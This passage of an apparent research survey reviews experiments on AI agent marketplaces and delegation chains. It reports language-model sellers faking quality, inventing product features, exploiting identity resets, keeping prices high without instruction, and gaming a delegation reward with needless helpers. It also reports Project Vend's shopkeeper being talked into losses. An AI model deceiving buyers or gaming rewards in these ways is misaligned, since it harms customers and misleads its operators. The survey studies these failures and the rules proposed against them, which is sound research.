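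The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If these people had supplied trust scores, the two models would probably have scored nearly the same, though this is an inference because the market had no ratings. The participants were also colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

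Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) involved more attempts at deception. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop for human customers. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The second version used newer models and better tools, and largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

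Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents running on the same model, which gave them the same blind spots. A checker in a delegation chain could fail the same way if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

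Some employees got their way by making claims without evidence. During a vote on the manager's name, one told the shopkeeper that everyone in their part of the organisation supported a particular choice. The shopkeeper accepted this, so one person's word counted as many votes, as with Sybil identities. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that an employee had won the job, and the people running the trial had to step in.

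## Experiments on sellers: false quality claims, price fixing and the rules tried against them

AI sellers can mislead their customers as well as be misled by them, as the seller in Project Vend was. To find out when they do, researchers have built markets in which lying is profitable, then changed the rules or the sellers' instructions.

### A market where lying pays

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop with ten seller agents and ten buyer agents that traded for ten rounds. They ran each version of the market five times. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

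The platform set the prices, and sellers chose what to produce and how to advertise it.

| Product | Cost to the seller | Price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $1 from an honest low-quality sale. Selling a low-quality product as high quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. With a production budget of $18 a round, a seller could make a profit of $16 by selling four high-quality units honestly, or $54 by selling nine low-quality units as high quality.

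Buyers learned the true quality of each purchase after paying, then gave it a thumbs up or down. Everyone could see a seller's totals after a delay. But buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings, so a bad record didn't reduce a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have faked the quality of every unit.

The GPT-4o sellers cheated much less than that. In an average run they sold 357 units, including 46 fakes (13%). The paper also reports 132 fake listings per run, or 26% of the total, for the ratings-only market, and doesn't reconcile the two figures. Sellers earned about $12 each per round, less than the $16 they could have made by selling only honestly advertised high-quality goods.

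The instructions may explain some of this restraint. They told sellers to maximise profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, but also said that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not purchase everything. A seller that believed this had a reason to protect its rating, even though ratings did not affect sales.

### Five weaknesses of ratings

In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller how it would act in five situations where ratings give buyers little protection. Each question had two possible answers, and the sellers did not remember the questions afterwards.

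| Weakness | What the seller said it would do | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close | Sell low quality for a last profit | 100% |
| Sellers can reset their identity | Drop a name with bad reviews and start again | 63% |
| New sellers have no history | Sell low quality while buyers can't check | 43% |
| A good rating is useful later | Cut prices to build a rating quickly | 23% |
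| Ratings appear late | Cheat before the bad ratings show | 16% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit these weaknesses without being told to. The answers are weak evidence for this because some of the questions were leading. The first question asked whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize your final profit". The question about cutting prices described something that sellers in this market couldn't do.

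The sellers' behavior also differed from their answers. If all ten had switched to low quality in the last round, that round would have had no high-quality goods, but the average number of high-quality units never fell below 13. From the second round on, it was at least as high as the number of low-quality units. The evidence for identity resets is better, as sellers used them about once each per run.

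### A deposit behind the claim

In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a "truth warrant", a form of stake. The seller deposited $8 behind a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share p of warranted fakes, the seller's average profit on each is

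6 − 8p dollars

This falls below the $4 from an honest sale once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Genuine high-quality units sold | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The number of fakes varied widely between runs, so the five runs indicate the direction of the change more reliably than its size. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers also found that warrants reduced cheating.

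The threat of losing the deposit can't fully explain the improvement. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything, so a seller maximising profit would have sold fakes without a warrant. The 14 remaining fakes added $84 to the sellers' profit, or $6 each, so that figure includes no forfeited deposits. Either the sellers left those fakes unwarranted, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals omit the penalties. Reading about warrants in the instructions may itself have drawn the sellers' attention to honesty.

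The researchers then let sellers talk to one another and posted messages about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment to tempt them into fraud. With ratings alone, the number of fakes fell to between 7 and 10 per run instead of rising, perhaps because the sellers could now talk. Warrants reduced it to zero under the fee message and one under the loan message, but only to eight under the price-war message.

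### Newer models and the wording of their instructions

Erlei and Meub tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, in the market where customers can't tell whether they need a cheap or an expensive treatment. They varied one sentence in the sellers' instructions. The table shows how often sellers chose the cheap treatment for a big problem, which meant the customer paid for a treatment that didn't work. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

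| Seller | Customers can't recognise sellers | Customers can recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | almost 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The sentence about goals mattered far more than whether customers could recognise a seller. Without a stated goal, GPT-5.1 cheated about as much as a profit-maximiser would, although the instructions asked it to find a strategy for the game. Sellers pursuing the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money on average, so they wouldn't survive long in a real market. A seller's operator chooses the goal, and a buyer can't see it.

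Legal liability, which required sellers to solve the customer's problem, helped more reliably than reputation. Every customer took part under this rule, but sellers without a fairness or joint-payoff goal still overcharged. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single-round markets.

Not all newer models cheat by default. In *BazaarBench*, GPT-5.5 rarely overstated an item's condition, even when instructed to exploit others. The ordinary instructions in *BazaarBench* were to describe items truthfully, while those in the treatment market didn't mention honesty.

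However, telling AI sellers to be honest isn't always enough. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash write competing product listings. Each model saw some of a product's true features and could add more. Despite an instruction to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false.

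Of five other wordings of the instruction, only a warning that spelled out the penalty for lying made much difference. It lowered the share to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the other two models stayed above 70%.

### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace often can't check whether a product is really waterproof, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only the complaint rate and the seller's current score, which runs from 0 to 1:

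penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × score) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

The marketplace chooses c, and there is no penalty if complaints are below 7.5%, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The model assumes that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints. The penalty is therefore larger for sellers with high scores. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much as one with a score of zero.

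Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. Buyers were better off because they moved away from sellers with low scores. But the penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They kept inventing features even when this lost them sales, so they lied more than a profit-maximising seller would.

The sellers changed their behavior only when software added a note after their score fell. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider recent changes, but it didn't mention honesty. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A general note sent at the same times had no effect.

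Reputation theory assumes that sellers recognize that lying now will reduce their later income. These models often needed help to make that connection. A marketplace could send its selling agents notes that point it out, but an operator that profits from lying could filter them out.

### Eight rules in a barter market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a public reputation score with other rules. Its market had three goods and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one good and needed the other two. Agents lost 1 point for each unit they produced and gained 3 for each needed unit they consumed, and a fifth of stored goods spoiled each round. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and any agent could accept goods and deliver nothing in return.

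The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own total utility and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate. After 50 rounds, they began adding agents programmed to always cheat. By round 151, these made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average number of points an honest agent earned over 200 rounds.

| Rule | How it works | Points | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
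| Mediation | If both sides agree, a neutral program completes the exchange | 1,556 | +29% |
| Network rewiring | Agents see public scores and can change trading partners | 1,352 | +12% |
| Governance | Software warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 1,288 | +7% |
| Baseline | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and whoever breaks the deal pays a penalty | 1,130 | −7% |
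| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 | −9% |
| Judicial | Victims pay to file complaints and can win compensation | 852 | −30% |
| Costly sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

The public score was nine tenths of the old score plus one tenth of the latest result, which counted as 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. One fraud therefore lowered a perfect score only to 0.9. Agents in every version also had their own records of past partners, so they may have learned little from the public score.

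Each rule had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Agents with public scores were already behind the baseline in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. In a later run under mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs that used a language model, and honest agents earned 14% more. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs raised earnings by adding trade to the market. This change is larger than the gap between reputation and the baseline, but it also comes from a single run and could be due to chance. Mediation's 29% lead is more convincing, but it also needs repeating.

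More trade didn't mean more welfare. Agents completed 12,563 trades in the baseline, 8,330 under mediation and 2,717 under contracts. Contracts took several steps, and agents broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Under mediation, agents used the program for 58% of trades, and honest agents didn't cheat in the trades they made directly. A selfish agent can benefit from dealing honestly with a neighbour because the neighbour remembers it.

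Mediation resembles escrow. It works here because a program can count units of a good, though a program couldn't check whether B's battery report was accurate.

The strongest attack on mediation combined gossip with offers designed to waste honest agents' goods, and it reduced those agents' earnings by 13%. Saboteurs mentioned real trades and added suspicions that nobody could check, for instance that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Reviewers could make similar insinuations in written ratings.

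Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also found that reputation did less than mediation, this time with six different models playing together. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. On a scale where 0 is the result if everyone cheats and 1 the result if everyone cooperates, the averages were:

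- no special rule: 0.07
- reputation, with a partner's recent record visible: 0.32
- reputation, with the records of that partner's past partners as well: 0.23
- repeated play with the same partner: 0.59
- mediation: 0.70
- contracts: 0.80

Tewolde and colleagues proved that reputation can, in theory, sustain full cooperation in these games if players see enough history and expect to keep playing. But the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record. Contracts worked much better in these games than in the barter market, probably because players agreed on one contract for a simple game instead of negotiating a new one for every trade.

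### Escaping a bad score

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how well a public score for sellers works when sellers can reset their identities. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one operator controlled up to nine of the sellers. The researchers assigned this operator to sell poor cars as good ones, so the test doesn't show whether sellers choose to deceive. When the score of one of its sellers fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that seller with a new one that started at 0.8.

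With Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as buyers, three false sellers took less than 5% of revenue, and nine took between 10% and 17%. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the false sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could also examine prices and their own past purchases, so it isn't clear how much the scores helped. When there were six false sellers, telling buyers to check listings more carefully reduced those sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%.

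A starting score of 0.8 makes identity reset attractive, because newcomers pay almost none of the dues that Friedman and Resnick's theory calls for.

### When sellers keep prices high

Sellers can also harm buyers without lying. Economists had already found in simulations that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that those programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them.

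In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer published the first experiments on price fixing by language-model agents. The agents kept prices high without communicating or being told to collude. The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o with two pricing prompts, labelled "collusive" and "competitive".

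More recent work shows that the information an agent receives also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Competition should push prices close to cost in such a market, and most of the standard learning algorithms tested ended up with prices near that level.

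Language-model agents could keep prices high if they saw all past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. When two competing agents instead received summaries of past results and updated their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices moved towards cost. These agents' prompts didn't tell them to coordinate on high prices, so inspecting a seller's prompt and model isn't enough to predict what it will charge.

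*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical sellers, whereas real markets mix different systems. Differences between sellers might make high prices harder to maintain, but not always. When Bichler and colleagues combined two setups, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other sold just below it, with both prices above cost. The researchers avoid calling this collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning.

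Other AI sellers cut prices too far rather than keeping them too high. Karten and colleagues had five sellers compete for a simulated year and ran each setting three times. When each customer compared three sellers, 87% of the Gemini 3 Flash sellers and 67% of the GPT-5.4 sellers went bankrupt because they undercut one another until prices were below cost. The survivors then charged more than three times the cost of the goods. No Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller went bankrupt, and their average price was about twice the cost of the goods.

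All sellers in a run used the same model, though their instructions could differ, so these results don't predict what would happen if the three models competed with each other. One remedy was to tell some sellers never to price below cost, whatever their rivals did. That prevented some bankruptcies, but a shared price floor could also help sellers keep prices high.

### Why a trust score misses price fixing

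Suppose five sellers each charge $6 for a reliable battery report and then all raise the price to $9. Every buyer still gets what the seller promised, so ratings and completion rates stay the same. Agent Exchange counts price when it ranks bids, but this doesn't help if all the bids rise together.

High prices may improve a seller's trust score. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a seller stays honest to keep earning its profit margin, and price fixing increases that margin. A price war removes the margin, and with it the seller's reason to protect its reputation. Patient sellers also have more reason both to deliver good work and to avoid undercutting one another, because they care more about future income.

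To detect price fixing, a marketplace would have to compare prices with costs, or check whether prices fall when sellers can no longer see what their rivals charge. Public records of x402 payments help buyers check a seller's history, but they could also make price fixing worse by showing sellers their rivals' prices in detail. Access to such detailed price records kept prices high in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. Nobody has yet tested whether public payment records have this effect in a live agent market.

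## Experiments on chain length: what is lost as tasks are passed on

In most of the experiments so far, a buyer dealt directly with the agent that did the work. If research agent B passes part of the battery report to agent C, the report can turn out worse even when nobody cheats, because B may brief C badly or misread what C sends back. Researchers have measured such losses in systems where one operator runs all the agents and the agents share the same goal.

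### Depth limits of 1, 2 and 3 compared

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAIGE, a system in which an agent can hand parts of its job to helpers, and tests it on four benchmarks. The researchers varied the depth limit on two of them, with all the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of these two benchmarks scores research reports against checklists drawn from experts' reports, and the other scores everyday tasks that involve instructions and files.

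The table shows the results with at most four agents, including the first. Developers measure and bill model use in tokens, which are word fragments.

| Maximum depth | Research score | Tokens read, research | Everyday score | Tokens read, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one agent alone) | 51.5 | 2,805 million | 53.6 | 189 million |
| 1 | 55.2 | 2,745 million | 71.8 | 185 million |
| 2 | 54.9 | 3,102 million | 66.4 | 261 million |
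| 3 | 52.2 | 2,993 million | 63.2 | 272 million |

One layer of helpers improved both scores without using more input. Adding a second layer lowered the score on the everyday tasks by 5.4 points and raised the number of tokens read by 41%. On the research reports, the second layer barely changed the score, and a third lowered it by nearly three points.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of three, five and six agents. Raising the maximum depth from 1 to 2 lowered the score in all eight cases. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered the score in four of six cases and increased it by less than half a point in each of the other two. They give no margins of error for these scores, so chance may explain any one small gap, but it is less likely to explain a drop in all eight cases.

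A higher depth limit didn't add agents here, because the cap on their number stayed the same. With four agents, a depth limit of 1 means that one agent has up to three helpers, while a limit of 3 also allows the four to work in a single line. The drop in scores therefore has to do with how the agents were arranged. Extra agents didn't help either. At depth 1, a team of up to six scored 64.0 on the everyday tasks and read nearly twice as many tokens as a team of four.

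### Where a job can be cut

Yuan and colleagues explain these results by how the steps of a job depend on one another. They draw each step as a point and connect it to any later step that needs its result. Sometimes only one connection links two parts of the drawing. They call this connection a "bridge edge", and it is a good place to divide the job because only one result has to pass between the parts. In the battery example, B needs one table of prices from C, and C needs to know nothing about the rest of the report.

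The everyday tasks averaged 2.8 such connections, which would divide a job into about four parts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is why four agents did best. One layer of helpers is enough for four parts, so a second layer adds handovers at points where the job doesn't naturally divide.

Programming jobs could be split in fewer places. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a single agent solved 76.7%, while four systems that used helpers solved between 67.5% and 75.5%. In one failed attempt, agents had to build the video game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The plan left out the fact that the build settings depended on the processor's memory layout. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't causing the problem, and another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked.

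### Gains from deeper chains

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) got good results with much deeper chains in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. They trained small models to decide when to delegate, how to write the brief and how to combine the answers. Every agent in the tree used the same model, and during training each received a reward for completing its own assignment.

The tasks included a crafting game in which an agent has to make an item and its ingredients. The others were web research and questions about very long transcripts, with partial credit for some answers.

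| Task | One agent alone | Agent that can delegate | Maximum depth in the test | Depth used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, hardest level | 20% | 88% | 12 | Up to 10 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 4 | 2.9 on average where both succeeded, 4 where only the delegating agent did |
| Long transcripts | 20% | 32% | 2 | 1 in nearly all successful runs |

These results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues less than they seem to. Gandhi and colleagues compared delegation with no delegation and didn't compare a limit of 1 with a higher one. On that comparison the two studies agree, because four agents with a depth limit of 3 also outscored a single agent on both benchmarks in Yuan and colleagues' depth tests. The transcript task even supports a low limit, because the agents could have used two layers of helpers and almost always used one.

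The crafting game also suits deep chains unusually well. An agent needs planks to make a beehive and logs to make planks, so each assignment is a smaller version of the one above it. The item's name is a complete brief, and software can check whether the helper made it. Few jobs in an agent market are like this. B's report, for example, doesn't break down into smaller battery reports, and no program can confirm that a paragraph about the market is right.

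Training probably matters as well. Yuan and colleagues used models with no special training in SAIGE's way of working. Gandhi and colleagues trained the agents that assigned tasks together with those that received them, and they note that earlier work had struggled to show any gain beyond one layer. Agents from different companies would not usually have trained together, so a market resembles Yuan's study more than Gandhi's.

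The gains required many more steps in some tasks. On web research questions that both approaches solved, the delegating agent took 121 steps, compared with 5 for the single agent, and 18 times as long. On the hardest crafting tasks, it took nearly three times as many steps but finished in less than half the time, because helpers worked in parallel. A buyer that pays for each step would care about the number of steps even when the work finishes sooner.

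### How deep agents go without a limit

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tests an agent called DOLORES without a fixed depth limit. DOLORES breaks a question into steps and calls a fresh copy of itself for any step that needs more planning, and the copy can do the same. Its developers recorded the maximum depth reached in each of 14,148 runs, using three models on four benchmarks of research and reasoning.

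The average maximum depth was 2.9. Only 12 runs, or 0.08%, went deeper than 10, and all 12 finished. The developers recommend a depth cap, such as 10, for practical use because it would stop endless delegation and leave more than 99.9% of runs unaffected.

The effect of a limit of 3 or 5 is much less certain, because the published figures give only the average and the share above 10. If a share p of the runs reached depth 4 or more, the average would be at least 4p, so p can be at most 2.88/4, or 72%. By the same calculation, at most 48% of runs went deeper than 5. The true shares could be far lower, but an average of 2.88 isn't evidence that a limit of 3 would be harmless.

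A run interrupted by a limit also might not fail, because an agent that can't delegate a step may still do it alone. In Yuan and colleagues' depth tests, the tighter limit improved the work. In the web research results, however, the delegating agent used all four available levels on the questions that only it solved, so a limit of 3 might have kept it from solving them. A limit of 5 would have allowed those answers but stopped the longest crafting chains.

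A call-depth limit of 10 would have stopped almost nothing in either study. It guards against runaway delegation but restrains little else. If each agent hires three others, the limit allows 88,573 agents.

DOLORES's depth also depended partly on its developers, who wrote five to ten examples for each benchmark to show how to divide such questions. When they removed the examples from the version running on Qwen3-32B, scores fell by 70% on average. Different examples might well have produced deeper or shallower chains. The system also used nearly 13 times as many tokens as the alternatives tested, and an agent that had to pay a seller for every call might delegate less. The ordinary coding sessions that He examined contained no nested helpers.

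### Passing facts along a chain

Depth experiments measure the finished job, so they can't separate a bad handover from bad work. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, isolated the handover. Each test began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a task, a deadline, a budget and something the team must not do. Agents passed the brief along for six hops, each rewriting it for the next, which saw only that message. The model DeepSeek-v4-flash then answered twelve questions from the final message alone, and software compared its answers with the original facts.

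When DeepSeek-v4-flash also did the relaying, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every message format. All of them survived when the agents wrote in plain prose and were told to keep every fact, name and number. If each hop had lost 3%, the rate used earlier to illustrate the compound-loss formula, six hops would have lost 17%. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent put the brief into the required format, and later hops added very little.

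Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, lost far more. The table shows the share of facts that survived in four of the five formats.

| Message format | After one hop | After six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 82% |
| Form with six fixed headings | 80% | 75% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 82% | 61% |
| Free list of labels and values | 77% | 62% |

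The small model had trouble fitting the brief into a form with fixed headings, but most of the facts it did enter survived later hops. Careful prose preserved more facts at first but kept losing them. If both trends continued, the form would preserve more facts than the prose after nine or ten hops, though Zeng warns that this goes beyond what the experiment measured. The right depth limit therefore depends on the weakest model in the chain, and a principal in an open market may not know which model that is.

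Zeng also had each agent decide which part of the brief was most urgent and explain why before passing it on. Messages grew by 24% to 53%, but the stronger model's accuracy after six hops changed by less than two percentage points.

In the chains that used the small model, Zeng also replaced the task owner's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name survived to the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, and did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. This shows that a reliable chain passes on mistakes as reliably as facts, but it doesn't test the later agents' judgement, because they had no way to know the name was wrong.

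Copying a brief is also easier than delegating a job. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes the difference to agents there having to transform the material. An agent that hires another also has to choose what to mention and put it in its own words.

### What the hiring agent adds and what it doesn't see

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of handover over one hop in *Lost in Delegation*. The agents had to find simple facts, such as the publication years of several books or the growth rates of several economies. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an agent without web access could hire a copy of itself with access. The copy received a written request and returned only its final answer. The four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

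| Average accuracy | Facts from before the model's training ended | Facts from afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Must delegate each search | 77% | 66% |
| May delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

Delegation barely lowered scores when the hiring agent could already know the answer, but lowered them by 9 to 11 points when it couldn't. This is a problem for a market, because agents have the most reason to hire when they lack the information themselves. Agent A, for example, needs help because it doesn't know current battery prices. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% when it had to delegate, while Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of eight tests.

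Some of the losses came from the request. The hiring agents often added details to help the search, and for unfamiliar items these details were usually wrong. When a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its helper to look up a song of the same name by Lord Huron. The helper correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel. If the hiring agent rated its helper on this job, an honest seller would lose part of its score because of the hiring agent's mistake.

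Delegation also reduced accuracy because the hiring agent couldn't see what had gone wrong for its helper. When websites refused automated visitors, a single agent still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent can see that a page is blocked and try another source, but a hiring agent sees only its helper's answer. In some cases, it sent the helper back to the site that had just refused it.

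Stojanovska and colleagues say only that this lost information "may contribute" to the gap, with good reason. The blocked pages differed between arrangements, and blocks were more common under delegation, so the affected items may have been harder. When the researchers told helpers to report failed searches, results improved only a little. Better error reports alone probably won't make delegation as accurate as direct work.

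Hiring agents also asked for the same work again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about recent ones, though they rarely rejected a correct answer outright. These helpers were free, but in a market A would pay twice for the battery report.

### Errors that don't need a chain

Long jobs go wrong even when nobody retells the task. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models documents from 52 fields and asked them to make an edit and then reverse it. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference was an error. The researchers repeated this until the model had made 20 edits.

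Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest of the 19 models tested, lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Each edit was made in a fresh session, but the model always received the complete documents and a clear instruction from the researchers, so no agent had to summarise the job for another. A call-depth limit would not prevent this loss, because even with a limit of 0 the first agent would still make the 20 edits.

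After six edits, these three models had already lost 9% to 15%, while Zeng's stronger relay lost less than 3% of its facts over six hops. The documents, models and scoring differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that changing a document is riskier than passing on a message. A principal that saw a poor result from a long chain could easily blame the handovers for errors that a single agent would also have made.

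More than 80% of the loss for the three strongest models came from occasional failures that lowered the score by at least a tenth in one pair of edits. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such failure. The loss also depended on the type of work, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without any. Checking a document after each major edit might therefore protect it better than shortening the chain, although Laban and colleagues didn't test this.

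These losses may have shrunk since the study came out in April. GPT-4o, released in 2024, preserved 15% of the content over 20 edits, and GPT-5.4 preserved 72%.

### Agents with interests of their own

The measured effects of call depth all come from agents with one operator and one goal. There are reasons to expect different results in a market, and none of these experiments varies depth among agents that are paid or that pursue their own interests. Liu, Shang and Jin came closest by simulating a market, but they compared hiring with working alone rather than chains of different lengths.

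Hidden failures could be more common in a market. A helper gains nothing by failing to mention a blocked page, but a seller that admits it couldn't find current prices may lose its fee, so it has a reason to send old ones and say nothing. Erlei and Meub's payoff-maximising sellers always took a similar chance to save money at the customer's expense. Nobody has measured how often such a seller would hide a failed search from a buyer further up a chain.

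Chains might also grow longer than the work requires. One of Gandhi and colleagues' training runs gives a hint of this. In their main design, any bonus for delegation depended on the share of helpers that succeeded. When they gave the bonus for each successful helper instead, the agent began launching many helpers on easy and unnecessary tasks, and its success rate later collapsed. A middleman that takes a fee for every job it passes on would have a similar incentive.

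Markets could also make delegation more useful than these experiments suggest. The helpers generally ran on the same model as the agent that called them and had no information a single agent couldn't have reached. A seller like C may have its own data. To measure both effects, an experiment would have to give C such data, let B keep whatever it doesn't spend on C, and compare the finished reports under different depth limits.

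## Proposals, contracts and law: who sets the limits and who pays for failure

In most of the markets described so far, buyers use trust scores to choose sellers, and a separate rule limits spending or delegation. Three proposals combine the two, so that an agent's record determines how much it may spend and whether it may hire other agents.

### Authority that rises and falls with the score

Tomašev and colleagues call their version graduated authority. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could hold standing permissions if it belongs to a known organisation, has a current safety certificate or has a reputation above a set level. For sensitive work, such as handling health records, it would get access only for the length of the task, and sometimes a person would have to approve it first. An agent that can do a job but can't judge other agents would need an outside verifier's approval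 before hiring any.

Tomašev and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a framework in which each buyer would choose its own threshold and a governing body would set "safety floors", meaning checks that sellers can't skip to save money. Sellers would show a log of completed tasks and signed credentials for particular skills, so that success at easy jobs wouldn't earn them authority over hard ones.

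They would also revoke authority automatically. If B's score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel B's active permissions along the delegation chain, including any B had passed to C. This would contain a compromised agent quickly, but it would also make false complaints more damaging. If permissions depended on a plain average of ratings, like the one Xiong and colleagues examined, a single hostile rating could stop B midway through the battery report.

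### Tiers earned in an audit

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would ignore customers' ratings and test the agents directly. The results would decide how far up a ladder of permissions an agent may climb:

1. carry out small tasks that someone has approved in advance
2. accept contracts with verified objectives
3. negotiate contracts on its own
4. create other agents or delegate to them
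5. modify itself

Each step comes with a larger budget, and an agent certified only for the third step can't delegate at all.

An agent takes three kinds of test. The first measures whether it still follows instructions when they are compressed to different lengths. In the second, an examiner questions it over five turns and ends with an invented fact to see whether the agent accepts it. The third presents an ethical dilemma while a made-up institution applies pressure. The agent's weakest result sets its tier, so an agent that qualifies for the fifth tier on two tests and the second tier on the other stays in the second.

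The system discounts older certificates by multiplying each test score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the audit and λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 1% a day, a score of 0.80 counts as 0.59 after a month. This decay is fast at first and slower later, although Baxi describes it the other way round. Agents also face surprise audits, and any change to the underlying model cancels the certificate, so an operator couldn't keep it after switching to a cheaper model.

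When one agent hires another, the hired agent needs its own certificate for the task, and the hiring agent is liable for the hired agent's violations. A chain of agents has the tier of its lowest-tier member. Adding an agent can therefore reduce what the chain may do but never increase it, although the rule doesn't limit how many agents a chain can have.

One of the proofs Baxi offers in support of the design has a gap. It is meant to show that the market never becomes less safe as it grows, where safety is the average robustness of its agents, weighted by the money each has at risk. The proof shows that a newcomer adds to the total, but a newcomer with below-average robustness lowers the average. If one agent has a robustness of 0.9 with $100 at risk, and a second joins with 0.5 and $20, the average falls to 0.83. Another proof shows that each agent's exposure can't exceed the budget for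 its tier. Exposure there means the penalties an agent could owe, so the cap doesn't limit what a buyer could lose.

The market itself is untested. Baxi ran earlier versions of the audits on seven to nine models, found a correlation of 0.08 between robustness and model size, and concluded that the two are unrelated. This is weak evidence, because with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The audits may still measure something useful.

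The design also excludes the battery report, because agents may earn money only for tasks that software can check. Baxi names open-ended research as a task that doesn't qualify. One suggested workaround is a human co-signer who accepts liability for the parts that software can't verify.

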